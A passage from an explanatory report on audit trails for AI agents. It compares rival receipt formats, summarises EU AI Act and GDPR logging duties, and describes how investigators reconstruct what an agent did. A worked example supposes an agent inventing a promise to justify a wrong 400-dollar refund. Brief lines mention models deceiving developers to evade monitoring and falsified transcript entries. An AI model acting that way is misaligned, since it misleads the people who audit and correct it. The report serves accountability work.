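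They agree less on what a record must contain. For a tool call, all five require the time, the name of the tool or action, and some kind of decision or result. Sahu's draft makes the agent's name optional, and Farley's receipt for an access decision has no field for it. Only Dembowski and xkumakichi require the record to identify whoever the agent was acting for.

Even fields with the same name can be incompatible. The formats in Sharif, Sahu and Dembowski each have a 64-character field called prev_hash that links a record to the one before, but each format computes it from different bytes, as the table shows. If an auditor used a program written for Dembowski's format to check a signed log in Sharif's, the program would find the field, compute a different digest, and falsely report tampering.

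Suppose the shop's auditor receives the 400-dollar case in each format.

| Fact | Sharif | Farley | Sahu | Dembowski | xkumakichi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refused refund | "denied" | "deny" | success is false | "denied" | success is false, with failure type "error" |
| The payment held for approval | "escalated" | "require_approval" | In params, under a name the shop chooses | No value for a hold | No value for a hold |
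| The 400 dollars | A digest, or an optional cost estimate | Only in a separate type of receipt for spending | Readable in params, if the shop includes it | A digest | A digest |

A converter could easily change "denied" to "deny", but it couldn't recover the 400-dollar amount from a digest, or express the supervisor's approval in a format with no value for a held payment. The converted record would also need a new signature, from whoever ran the converter rather than from the shop.

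Programmers can overcome the technical differences by working together. The IETF slides report that seven independent parties tested their formats against one another before the July meeting, and that four separately written programs produced identical bytes. The work was fiddly, and one party learned "the hard way" that a digest had to cover an identifier's raw bytes and not the text that represents them. Mih says every draft restates such rules slightly differently, so each pair of formats needs its own debugging, and twelve formats make 66 pairs.

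### Are debugging and evidence too different?

OpenTelemetry gives engineers a common way to record steps, but it hasn't become an audit format. One explanation is that engineers and auditors want different things. An engineer looking into the refund wants the full prompt and the note on the order file, and may be happy to delete both after a week. An auditor wants fewer details, but needs them kept for years and needs to know that nobody has changed them.

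The drafts reflect this conflict. Sharif tells companies that need raw inputs and outputs for debugging to store them in a system separate from the audit log. The conflict helps explain why tracing formats haven't become audit formats, but not why twelve drafts written for auditing haven't merged.

### What counts as one action?

A better explanation for the rival drafts is that they record different things. According to xkumakichi, formats differ mainly in whether a record covers one call or a whole session, and in who vouches for it. The signer could be the agent that ran the tool, the party that delegated the work, the service that received the call, or a component in between. Hood makes the log's operator the signer, so that an agent can't forge its own history.

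Formats outside this group vary even more in what they record. Nelson's receipt records what a user authorised before the agent acted, while Sato's format includes a record for an entire session. The 2026 paper *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* starts earlier, with a log of the model's life cycle, including its training and deployment. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that the basic unit should be the tool call, because that is when identity, intent and permission have to match.

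The choice of what to count as an action affects what an auditor would conclude. The refund involved one session, three tool calls and one payment. If the shop counted tool calls, it would report that it had refused one action in three under its rules. If it counted only payments, it would report no refusals.

These units can fit together. As xkumakichi points out, a session record can contain receipts for individual calls. But that requires agreement on the smallest record, and each draft so far defines a different one. Of the technical explanations for the lack of a standard format, this disagreement has the most evidence.

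### Do committees work too slowly?

Agents change quickly, and the drafts change with them. The March version of Sharif's draft required eleven fields. The August version requires a twelfth, which shows whether the software wrote the record before or after the action, so records with only the original eleven no longer comply. Farley has changed the format of the link between receipts and the method for computing a policy's digest. xkumakichi's receipts don't state which version of the format they follow, which xkumakichi lists as a known limitation.

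Standards bodies can move fairly quickly when they agree on the task. In December 2025, SCITT asked its members whether to adopt a technical profile for its proofs of registration, and the document reached the IETF's steering group about six and a half months later, on 1 July 2026. Counting from November 2024, when a draft was first presented, the process took about 20 months. New models are released faster than that, but a group working at this pace could have produced a standard for agents' records by now if it had started when agents came into wide use.

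Agreeing on what to standardize has been the harder part. In March 2026, the IETF held a session only to survey work on agent communication, including efforts at the W3C, 3GPP and the Linux Foundation, according to the Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* (2026). In July, participants in another session strongly supported forming a working group on agent protocols but not its proposed scope, according to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*. The news site Forkast reported votes of 154 to 51 for forming the group and 124 to 38 against the scope.

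A format for audit records requires settling even more boundaries between groups. Kühlewind's request named six existing groups whose work overlaps with AUDIT's, including those responsible for OAuth and for identifying software. In the mailing-list thread *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, Kühlewind said the new group would have to rely on other groups for identifiers. So the delay seems to arise more because no committee has a clear claim to the work than because committees are slow.

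### Are vendors protecting their own formats?

A company has an advantage if only its own software can read its agent's records, since customers who leave may lose access to their history. Anthropic treats the format of Claude Code's transcripts as internal and changes it between versions. This is weak evidence of a commercial motive, because engineers who only wanted to keep improving their software would do the same.

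Some evidence also goes against this explanation. Employees of Ericsson and Microsoft are among the people behind the AUDIT request, and according to Mih, Microsoft's receipts already arrange JSON by the same standard method as many of the drafts. Large companies are evidently willing to work on at least some of the shared parts.

The commercial interests of smaller companies are easier to see in the drafts. Sahu's format is already in use in commercial software for Macs, and the draft attributes one unusual rule about the order of fields to "deployed practice". Farley's draft defines six types of receipt, including one that records the winner of a contest between two agents on an "arena" platform, which a shop that pays refunds would not need. Authors who have already built products naturally want a standard that fits those products. Merging two drafts forces at least one author to rewrite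 working code and deal with receipts that customers have already signed.

### Do secrets stand in the way?

Companies may be reluctant to put sensitive records into a format designed for sharing. All five drafts therefore advise or require companies to use digests in place of sensitive content. Secrecy has affected what the formats contain, but it has not prevented people from designing them.

The lack of a standard format makes audit logs and receipts harder to combine. xkumakichi leaves it to each company to decide how to convert a tool's input into bytes before computing its digest, so two companies could record the same payment and get different digests. They could match their records only if they had agreed on a conversion method beforehand.

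Deleting personal data causes another incompatibility. Under Sharif's rules, a company that has to erase a record replaces it with a tombstone, a stub that keeps the record's identifier and the digest of the original. Programs that follow Sharif's draft accept the resulting break in the chain, but a program that followed Sahu's or Dembowski's linking rule would treat it as tampering. Sharif's approach is sensible where privacy law requires deletion, but auditors have to ask why each record was erased, since a company could use a tombstone to remove an embarrassing refusal.

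### Nobody has had to exchange records

Most companies still read only their own agents' logs, so a private format is good enough. A shared format becomes valuable when a customer's bank, an insurer or a regulator wants to check many companies' records with one program, and so far few have asked to. The protocols that connect agents don't require one either. The June version of *SCITT AI-Agent Action Receipts* notes that A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, explicitly leaves out non-repudiation, which is proof of an action that the party responsible can't later deny. Two companies' agents could therefore follow A2A without exchanging any evidence of what they did.

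Several drafts were written in the expectation that the law would create the demand. Sharif's draft and Mih's slides both cite 2 August 2026 as the date the EU AI Act's logging duty would start to apply to high-risk systems, but the EU postponed that duty in July. Sahu adds that the Act requires logs without prescribing a format, so companies could meet the duty with twelve different formats.

The history of syslog, a common way for computers to send log messages, suggests that the lack of a standard format can last a long time. Eric Allman wrote syslog in the 1980s for the mail program Sendmail, and it spread to Unix systems and network equipment without a formal standard. The IETF published a description of existing practice in 2001 and a proper standard in 2009. According to the 2009 standard, a comparison of syslog versions on different systems found that all of them shared only a priority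 number at the start of each message.

Syslog was useful throughout those decades because administrators could write converters for whatever their machines produced. Sharif's draft takes advantage of this by letting companies export audit records as syslog messages, with the full record inside. Signed receipts are harder to convert than ordinary log messages because rearranging a receipt can invalidate its signature. Companies would have to keep every receipt in its original form, and auditors would need a separate checking program for each format. A long delay in agreeing on a standard would therefore cause more trouble for agents' records than it did for syslog.

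### Would extending OpenTelemetry be enough?

One could argue that no new format is needed. Many companies already use OpenTelemetry, and its developers could add fields for refusals, approvers and end users. Software companies would then support the new fields with their next update, without installing anything new. Kühlewind's request mentions OpenTelemetry as a project that might implement AUDIT's work.

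For a company's internal audits, this is probably right, because adding the missing fields to a system that engineers already run is cheaper than building a second one.

OpenTelemetry traces would be less useful to outsiders. Kühlewind and Birkholz argue that the store of audit records must be separate from the agent. They say an agent that records itself can produce useful data, but not proof for a third party, because the agent's operator could still deny it. Trace identifiers also don't include names or permissions, and tracing software samples and edits its data, which conflicts with keeping a complete, signed record. A company could address these problems by signing a small receipt at the enforcement point and putting the receipt's identifier in the trace. The receipt could use OpenTelemetry's field names, but the company would still need a format for signing and linking.

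### Would an early standard fix the wrong fields?

Others might prefer to wait, with good reason. Sharif admits that a log could follow every rule in the March version of the draft and still provide no evidence that a policy check had prevented anything. If the IETF had made that version a standard, companies would have built software with the same gap. Sahu's open questions include whether to number the receipts, whether to allow other signing methods and whether to change how the signed bytes are arranged.

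Toraman's August version shows that the people designing these formats are still learning what a record should distinguish. It separates three claims: that a named person approved this exact action beforehand, that the system that received the instruction succeeded, and that anything happened in the physical world. A standard with a single field for success, as in Sahu's draft, would combine all three. In the case of the broken lamp, "success" could mean that a supervisor clicked a button, that a payment company accepted an instruction, or that the customer had her money.

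Mih has proposed to SCITT that it standardise only the part every draft needs. The standard would set rules for turning a record into bytes, deriving an identifier from them and tying the record to a proof of registration. It deliberately would not define what the record means, so authors could keep competing over the fields. Programs could then check any record for changes, and one company's record could refer to another's without a special agreement between the two.

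This would remove much of the pointless variation, including the three versions of prev_hash. It wouldn't let an auditor check the shop's rule on refunds, because one company might still write "amount" where another wrote "total" or recorded only a digest. A useful standard would also need at least a few agreed fields, and the best candidates are those the drafts already share, such as the time, the tool and the decision. An auditor also needs the amount of a payment to check a spending limit, but none of the five drafts in the comparison requires a readable amount in the record of a tool call.

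## What does the law require to be recorded and kept?

The European Union's AI Act requires automatic logging only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The shop's refund agent is not one of them, and neither are ordinary coding agents. Even for high-risk systems, the requirement starts in December 2027 at the earliest, and the provider decides most of what a log contains. Data protection law already applies to any agent that handles personal data, and it limits how long a company may keep that data.

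### Which agents are high-risk?

The Act classifies a system by its purpose, whether or not it is an agent. Annex III lists sensitive uses. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement as examples, and notes that not every system in those sectors is high-risk. Annex I covers AI in products, such as medical devices and lifts, that already have their own safety laws.

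Agents that screen job applications or score people's creditworthiness are high-risk. The delivery company's agent is not high-risk when it books a parcel, but it would be if it also assigned work to drivers based on their past behaviour. A system in a listed area can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only converts documents into a standard layout. Its provider must document the reasons, and authorities can ask to see them.

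A company can also turn an ordinary agent into a high-risk one by giving it a new purpose. If the shop told a general office agent to rank job applicants, the shop would become the system's legal provider and take on the duty to log. The original vendor would normally have to help with documents and technical access, but not if it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The shop might then need a log that the vendor's software can't produce.

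The Act otherwise applies the same rules to agents as to any other AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It uses the term "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems.

### When do the duties start?

The Omnibus postponed the main duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates had not changed as of early October 2026. In the table, a provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work.

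| Duty | Who has it | Annex III uses | Annex I products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build in automatic logging (Article 12) | Provider | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Keep the logs (Article 19) | Provider | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Keep the logs (Article 26) | Deployer | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | Provider | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

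The reporting duty in Article 73 will probably have little effect before December 2027. The Omnibus did not postpone the duty itself, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives August 2026 as its starting date. But the rules that define a high-risk system are among those it postponed. The Act also exempts most systems that reach the market before the postponed rules apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

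Under the same exemption, a hiring agent first sold in November 2027 could go without Article 12 logs until its design changed significantly. Companies update agents often, but the Omnibus doesn't specify whether a new underlying model counts as a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

### What must a log contain?

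*Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its life. The events must be relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, to the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification systems, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a database. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The Act specifies no fields or file format for other high-risk systems, and Article 12 doesn't mention signatures or other protection against tampering.

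Suppose the shop buys an agent that sorts applications for warehouse jobs. The agent looks up an applicant's forklift licence, but the tool returns the expired licence of someone else with the same name. The agent gives the applicant 31 points out of 100 and recommends rejecting her. A recruiter confirms this and 39 other rejections with one click.

The agent's provider could design a log that records the time of each run, the software version, the application number, the score, the recommendation and the recruiter's confirmation. The provider could argue that these events are enough to monitor the system, since they would show a sudden rise in rejections. The table shows how far an investigator could answer the five questions using this log.

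| Question | What the log shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The agent recommended rejection and a recruiter agreed | The licence lookup |
| In what context? | The application number | The other person's licence, which caused the low score |
| Was it allowed? | A person confirmed the result | The pass mark and the rule in force that day |
| Who was responsible? | The recruiter's account | What the recruiter saw, and that one click covered 40 people |
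| Can we trust the record? | Nothing | Any way to detect a later change |

An authority might decide this log breaks Article 12, because nobody could use it to discover that the agent mistakes one person for another. The provider would have a reasonable defence, since the article requires only traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" and doesn't mention tool calls.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that even a log with inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions doesn't satisfy the article. It attributes many serious failures to breakdowns in delegation and human oversight, which such logs don't capture. The hiring case partly supports this argument. A record of the tool call and its result would show the wrong licence, but it wouldn't show that the recruiter approved 40 rejections without reading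 them. The paper's reading is stricter than the wording of Article 12, which doesn't mention delegation.

Engineering advice can also miss what is particular to agents. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends logging each output with its details, plus identifiers for the training data and the process that produced the model. These records would help a provider find out why a model scores badly in general, but would not show which licence the agent had read.

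### Will standards fill the gap?

A company that follows a harmonised standard (a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal) is legally presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. Once standards are ready, they could therefore turn Article 12's three purposes into a list of fields to log.

ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI logging, could help determine what a log should contain, but it prescribes no common format. Following it would not create a legal presumption of compliance unless the EU first adopted and cited a European version.

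### Who keeps the logs, and for how long?

Under Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a provider must keep automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. A deployer would break this rule if it deleted its hiring agent's only logs after 30 days, which is Claude Code's default for transcripts.

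Six months may still be too short, because a rejected applicant might learn only a year later that the shop had turned down most applicants from her neighbourhood. The Act would support a longer period if the system's purpose requires one, but the company decides this before anyone has complained.

Both articles cover only logs that the company controls. The shop controls the recruiter's approvals, the agent's provider may control the transcript, and neither controls the licence register's records. The Act partly addresses this by requiring the provider to have a written agreement with companies that supply its model, tools or services. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply, which could include a supplier's logs. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt.

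*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that these cover the AI systems in question, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. It gives no figures to support this. A company could test itself by asking someone to retrieve the complete log of one decision from five months ago.

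### What happens after a serious incident?

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident as soon as they establish that the system caused it or probably did, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider may send an incomplete report first. Good logs make these deadlines easier to meet because they help the provider work out quickly whether its system was involved.

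A serious incident means death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) proposes that a rights breach should count only if it interferes significantly with people's rights on a large scale. Mistakenly rejecting one job applicant would probably not qualify, but a hiring system that excluded people by ethnicity would. The provider could discover such a pattern only by comparing many decisions, so a log kept only for disputed cases would not reveal it.

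The provider must then investigate. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, but it does not have to wait for their permission. The draft guidance lists changes to log files among the things to consider, since they can prevent anyone from reconstructing the sequence of events. It also mentions overwriting data and switching off monitoring tools, but does not discuss deletion scheduled before the incident. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission had yet to publish the final guidance, which the Act required by August 2025.

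When the same company provides both the model and the high-risk system built on it, reports generally go to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority. The Omnibus lets the office order such a company to keep all data needed to check its compliance. That power is more useful to an investigator than Article 12's general wording, but it can't recover transcripts the company deleted before the order.

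Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office. This duty applies whether or not a customer uses the model for something high-risk, so it could cover some incidents with coding agents that Article 73 doesn't cover.

### What do US states require?

California and New York have focused on companies that develop the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these companies to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If lives are in immediate danger, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027 and allows large developers 72 hours to report.

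Neither law prescribes a format for logs of agents' actions. An incident report under California's SB 53 must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. A developer could supply all four without logging individual tool calls, but it may need such a log to notice the incident, since SB 53 covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring.

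Illinois's SB 315 concerns audits of large developers. An auditor can examine only the records a developer has kept, so an audit duty gives developers a reason to keep better ones. None of this would help the shop's customer, because the shop uses a model it did not develop.

### Data protection limits what a company can keep

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it no longer than its purpose justifies. People can also ask a company to erase their data. The AI Act leaves these rules in place, and its six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise.

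Agents make compliance harder because they read so much. The transcript of the refund contains the customer's name, her message and everything in the order file. If she had mentioned that she needed the lamp because of an eye disease, the transcript would contain health data too. An agent that searches an employee's inbox may copy into its transcript messages from dozens of people who never dealt with the agent. When one of them asks the company to erase their data, it has to search the transcripts, the exported events and any logs its suppliers keep for it, as well as the inbox.

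The right to erasure has exceptions, including for data that a company must keep by law or needs for legal claims. Once Article 19 applies, the provider of a hiring agent could cite it during the required period. The shop can't cite it, because its refund agent isn't high-risk. It would need another reason to keep each part of the record, such as accounting rules for the payment or a likely dispute for the customer's message. The possibility of auditing the agent one day is a weak reason to keep every conversation for ten years.

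### Is a digest of personal data still personal data?

A salted digest of a customer's message is usually personal data for the company that made it. The GDPR treats data as personal if someone can connect it to a person using additional information they could reasonably obtain. A shop that still has the message and the salt can recompute the digest and confirm whose message it was. If the receipt also contains the customer's order number, the digest is even easier to connect to her.

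In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that data with the names replaced by codes is not always personal data for everyone who holds it. It depends partly on whether the recipient has reasonable means to identify the person. An accountant who receives only the latest digest of a chain each evening probably can't identify anyone from it, but one who can also open the shop's order system may be able to.

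Deleting the message and the salt makes it much harder to connect a digest to the customer, but the other fields in the receipt may still identify her. The shop therefore can't assume that replacing text with digests takes its audit log outside the GDPR.

### Can a company satisfy both duties?

The simplest approach is to keep the receipt and its content for different periods. The shop might keep the amount, the time, the decision, the rule's version and the approval for several years, but delete the customer's message and the full transcript after six months unless a dispute has begun. The receipt would still prove that a supervisor approved 400 dollars, but the note about "400" would be gone, so the shop has to base the shorter period on how late complaints usually arrive.

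Encryption with a deletable key allows erasure without breaking a signed chain:

1. The shop encrypts the message with a key that it uses for nothing else, and stores the key separately.
2. It puts a digest of the encrypted text in the receipt, then signs and chains the receipt as usual.
3. When the retention period ends or the customer has a valid claim to erasure, the shop deletes every copy of the key.

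Deleting the key leaves the encrypted text in place but unreadable, and every signature and link stays valid. Replacing the record with a tombstone would break the chain. Deleting the key works only if no copy of it survives in a backup and no analyst has saved the readable text elsewhere. The shop should also delete the encrypted text where it can, since data protection authorities may still regard it as personal data and someone may one day break the encryption.

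Using a single key for a whole transcript is also a problem when the transcript concerns more than one person. The refund transcript concerns both the customer and the employee who wrote the note, so deleting the key at the customer's request would also remove evidence that the employee might need in a dispute with the shop. Using separate keys for the message and the note avoids this but leaves more keys to manage.

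The system also needs a way to suspend deletion. When someone disputes a payment or reports a serious incident, the shop should stop scheduled deletion of the affected records, record who ordered the pause and why, and resume deletion when the case closes.

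## How do investigators reconstruct what an agent did?

Investigators save the surviving records before they expire, put them in order, and check the account against a source the agent could not write to. This is often enough to establish what an agent did, but why it did so is harder to establish, because a step that came before a failure did not necessarily cause it, and the agent may behave differently on a second run.

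### Saving the records

Investigators first stop scheduled deletion. If the shop's harness deletes transcripts after 30 days and the accountant asks about the 400 dollars on day 28, an investigator has two days to save the fullest record of the payment.

Other records disappear sooner. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue describes incidents in which employees used AI tools outside their employer's control. Firewall records of connections to AI services are likely to disappear first, although they are often the clearest evidence of what data left the company and when. Wityak also says companies have repeatedly come back after three days to say they couldn't find a log or had never kept it.

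If the agent ran on an employee's computer, the investigator should take the machine out of use, because anything the employee does next may overwrite evidence that exists only in memory. The employee also shouldn't reopen the session to ask the agent what happened, because the answer would be another claim to verify and asking would add entries to the transcript.

A guide in SC Media lists six things to collect: the prompt and its context, the tools the agent could use, the log of its actions, the record of who gave it authority, its outputs and where they went, and a snapshot of its configuration. The snapshot is easy to forget, but the shop could change its instructions or goodwill rule the next morning.

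The investigator needs records from other systems as well as the transcript and the enforcement point's log. Network logs can reveal a connection that bypassed the enforcement point, but usually not the data sent over it. Cloud logs show which account created, changed or deleted something, and the affected system's own records show the result. The investigator computes a digest of each file on receipt and works on a copy, so that others can check that the investigation didn't alter the files.

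SC Media recommends that investigators find out whose authority the agent used by starting with the credential it presented and working back through each grant of authority to a person. A team that skips this step may block the wrong account during an incident.

### Building one timeline

Each system stamps events with its own clock, so the investigator has to work out how far the clocks differ by comparing their records of the same event. Suppose the shop's tool server sent the payment instruction at 14:05:51 by its own clock and received the reply at 14:05:53, while the payment company recorded the payment at 14:07:22. The payment must have happened between the instruction and the reply, so the company's clock was between 89 and 91 seconds ahead of the server's. The investigator subtracts 90 seconds from the company's times, keeps the originals beside them, and avoids conclusions that depend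 on a difference of a second or less.

Next, the investigator joins records from the two systems that describe the same event, preferably by an identifier that both stored, such as the payment's reference number. If the systems share no identifier, the investigator can match the amount, recipient and time, but should mark the match as an inference.

Investigators then have to separate attempts from effects. The shop's transcript contains two requests for 400 dollars, so someone adding up the tool calls would conclude that the agent had paid out 800, but the payment company's list contains only one payment of 400. Effects can also spread beyond the agent's own calls. SC Media gives the example of a changed database record that triggers automated processes in other systems before anyone notices the change.

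The investigator also draws lines from each step back to whatever it could have depended on. These connections have to be inferred because, as Nian and colleagues point out, a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on. They matter because, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) explains, an agent can fail without any error message, and the consequences of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later. In the refund, lines lead from the payment back to the approval, the refusal and the note on the order file. The line to the note means only that the model had read the note, which may or may not have influenced it.

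Finally, the investigator checks the account against a source the agent couldn't write to, in this case the payment company's list. A transcript is a poor choice for this check if the agent could access the file, and some transcripts from the Hugging Face intrusion contained falsified entries. The report should state what remains unknown and which record would have settled it.

### One missing record, two stories

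Suppose the accountant asks about the payment six weeks later. The transcript has expired, and the order system stores notes without dates or authors. The investigator can still build this timeline, with all times on the shop's clock.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:05 | The customer reports a broken lamp and asks for a refund | Chat history |
| 14:02:09 | The agent opens the order file | Order system's access log |
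| 14:02:10 | The harness sends the file's contents to the model | No record |
| 14:02:14 | The enforcement point refuses a refund of 400 dollars | Enforcement point's log |
| 14:05:50 | The supervisor approves a goodwill payment of 400 dollars | Enforcement point's log |
| 14:05:52 | 400 dollars leave the shop's account | Payment company |

The order file now contains the note about paying back 400. In one possible explanation, a colleague typed 400 instead of 40 before the customer wrote in, and the agent copied the mistake. In the other, the file contained no note at 14:02, the agent produced the wrong amount itself and invented a promise to justify it, and an employee who later noticed the payment added the note to make it look authorised.

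Both stories fit every surviving record. The enforcement point's log may contain the agent's stated reason, a promise to pay back 400, but the agent could have either copied or invented that reason. Signatures on the five surviving entries wouldn't show which story is true, because neither story requires anyone to have altered those entries. Yet the stories call for different responses, because one involves a careless note and a weak approval screen, and the other involves an unreliable agent and an employee who falsified a file.

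A backup of the order system from before 14:02 would rule out the second story if it contained the note. If it didn't, both stories would still be possible, since the colleague might have typed the note after the backup ran. The model provider's copy of the input would show which story is true, if the provider still had it. Investigators who have neither a backup containing the note nor the provider's copy should report both stories.

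### Why running the agent again doesn't reproduce the event

Investigators can send the agent the same message again, but it may well do something else. A model usually picks each word at random from a set of likely ones, so two runs can diverge early and end differently. The provider may have updated the model since the event. Web pages and files that the agent read may have changed. The agent's first run also changed things, so the order file may now show that the customer has received her money.

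Investigators can use two kinds of replay to answer different questions. In one, they feed the recorded model outputs and tool results back through the harness and the enforcement point without calling the model. This can show whether the rule in force that day would have refused the refund and held the goodwill payment, as recorded in the log. Because the model isn't run, this replay can't explain why it generated either request.

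Investigators can also restore the files and the conversation as they were at some point, disconnect any real payment system, and let the model continue from there. Repeating this many times shows how often the agent behaves in a certain way. Changing one thing, such as removing a note, tests whether it affects that behavior. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that nobody should claim an agent failed because of something in its history without this kind of test, since a reader of the transcript cannot tell a cause from something that occurred alongside it.

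Suppose the agent asks for 400 dollars in 17 of 20 runs with the note and in none of 20 without it. The note can clearly produce the mistake, which makes the careless-colleague story more plausible. But 20 runs without a failure are too few to rule out a true failure rate of up to about 14 percent without the note. The shop may handle thousands of refunds and is investigating this one because it went wrong, so it should expect to find an unusual event.

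A restored state may not reproduce the original run if the saved copy is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state several times and continued with fixed instructions in place of a model. The restored copies agreed with each other in all 24 cases, but they differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5 percent of the time and in 20 cases when the failure rate was 20 percent. The saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool would fail. Once the researchers saved and restored that position, all 24 matched the original.

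An investigator who only compared replays with each other would have missed the error. Comparing final results with the original would have missed it too, because they matched in all 24 cases, even where the earlier steps differed. The experiment doesn't show how much such differences affect a real model. If a provider hosts the model, an exact replay may be impossible, in which case the investigator has to compare how often each outcome occurs over many runs.

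### Which step was responsible?

Researchers have tested whether a language model can read a failed run and name the step that caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reported the first large test, using Who&When, a collection of 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Three specialists spent about 84 hours labelling the runs, and were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels before discussing them. The best accuracy was 53.5 percent for naming the responsible agent and 14.2 percent for naming the step.

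The scores were low partly because Who&When contains what the agents wrote but not what they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that at least 21 percent of the Who&When cases could not be reliably diagnosed from outputs alone. They built a new set of 220 failures with full inputs, tool logs and system settings. Their standard method identified the agent responsible for the failure in 65.9 percent of cases and the step where it went wrong in 30.3 percent. When they removed the inputs and settings, step accuracy fell to about 17 percent. Letting the method re-run parts of the task with the full record raised step accuracy only from 30.3 to 33.3 percent, so a company that has to choose would gain more from recording inputs than from building a replay system.

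The studies also disagree about which step to blame. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. In the refund, that is probably the agent's decision to trust the note. Chen and colleagues instead blame a later checker if its job was to catch the mistake, which would point to the supervisor's approval. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) looks for the first failure from which the agent did not recover. An investigator's finding about which step to blame could therefore depend on a definition that the shop never agreed to.

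*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares 72 methods. Some examine an agent's settings before it runs, while others watch it run or read the finished record. The tests on finished records use 126 of the Who&When failures and leave out the other 58, which come from a hand-built system and differ in format and length. GPT-5.5 did best in the main comparison. In separate tests, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2 and 50 percent, so current models still miss the labelled step about half the time.

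| Study | Failed runs | Step that counts as responsible | Correct step named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 184 | Earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | 220 | Point where failure became inevitable, allowing for later checks | 30.3% |
| Barke and colleagues | 170 | First failure from which the agent did not recover | About 36% to 82.5%, depending on the system |
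| Zhao and colleagues | 126 | Same labels as Who&When | 45.2% for GPT-5.5 |

The figures aren't directly comparable because the runs differ in length and difficulty. The 82.5 percent comes from a system whose runs typically had three steps. Zhao and colleagues add that one can't tell from a low score alone whether the method was weak or the record lacked detail.

A high score can also mislead. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that on one set of simulated retail tasks, a rule that always selected the last step as the point of failure was right 96 percent of the time. It beat every trained method in the test because the labels usually fell at the end. GPT-4o scored lower partly because it tended to select an early cause, which many investigators would consider a better answer than the point where the agent gave up.

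Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, avoid labels by testing whether a diagnosis works. They use a simulated online shop with refunds, recalls and damaged stock. A model reads a failed run, chooses one step and proposes a different action. The software restores the exact state before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue five times. It then does the same with the agent's original action, because some runs succeed on a second try without any help. The score is

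repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

If the agent succeeds in four of five runs with the correction and in one of five without it, the diagnosis scores 80 − 20 = 60 points. On 62 failures, averaging 66 steps each, the highest score among 13 models was 51.3 points, but the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. Always intervening at the last step, which scored well when diagnoses were compared with labels, lowered a strong model's score by 17.1 points on this test.

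Even this test finds a step where a correction would have prevented the failure, which may not be the step where the mistake began. At the shop, replacing the goodwill request with a message to a supervisor would have prevented the loss, but the mistake began with the note. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a related method that needs no proposed correction. The same model chooses a step again several times, and investigators measure how much the outcomes change. The evidence for this method so far comes from synthetic examples.

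### Using AI to read long logs

An agent can make hundreds of calls in a few seconds, so an investigator may need software for a first reading. Barke and colleagues estimate that people needed 62.5 hours to annotate their 170 runs.

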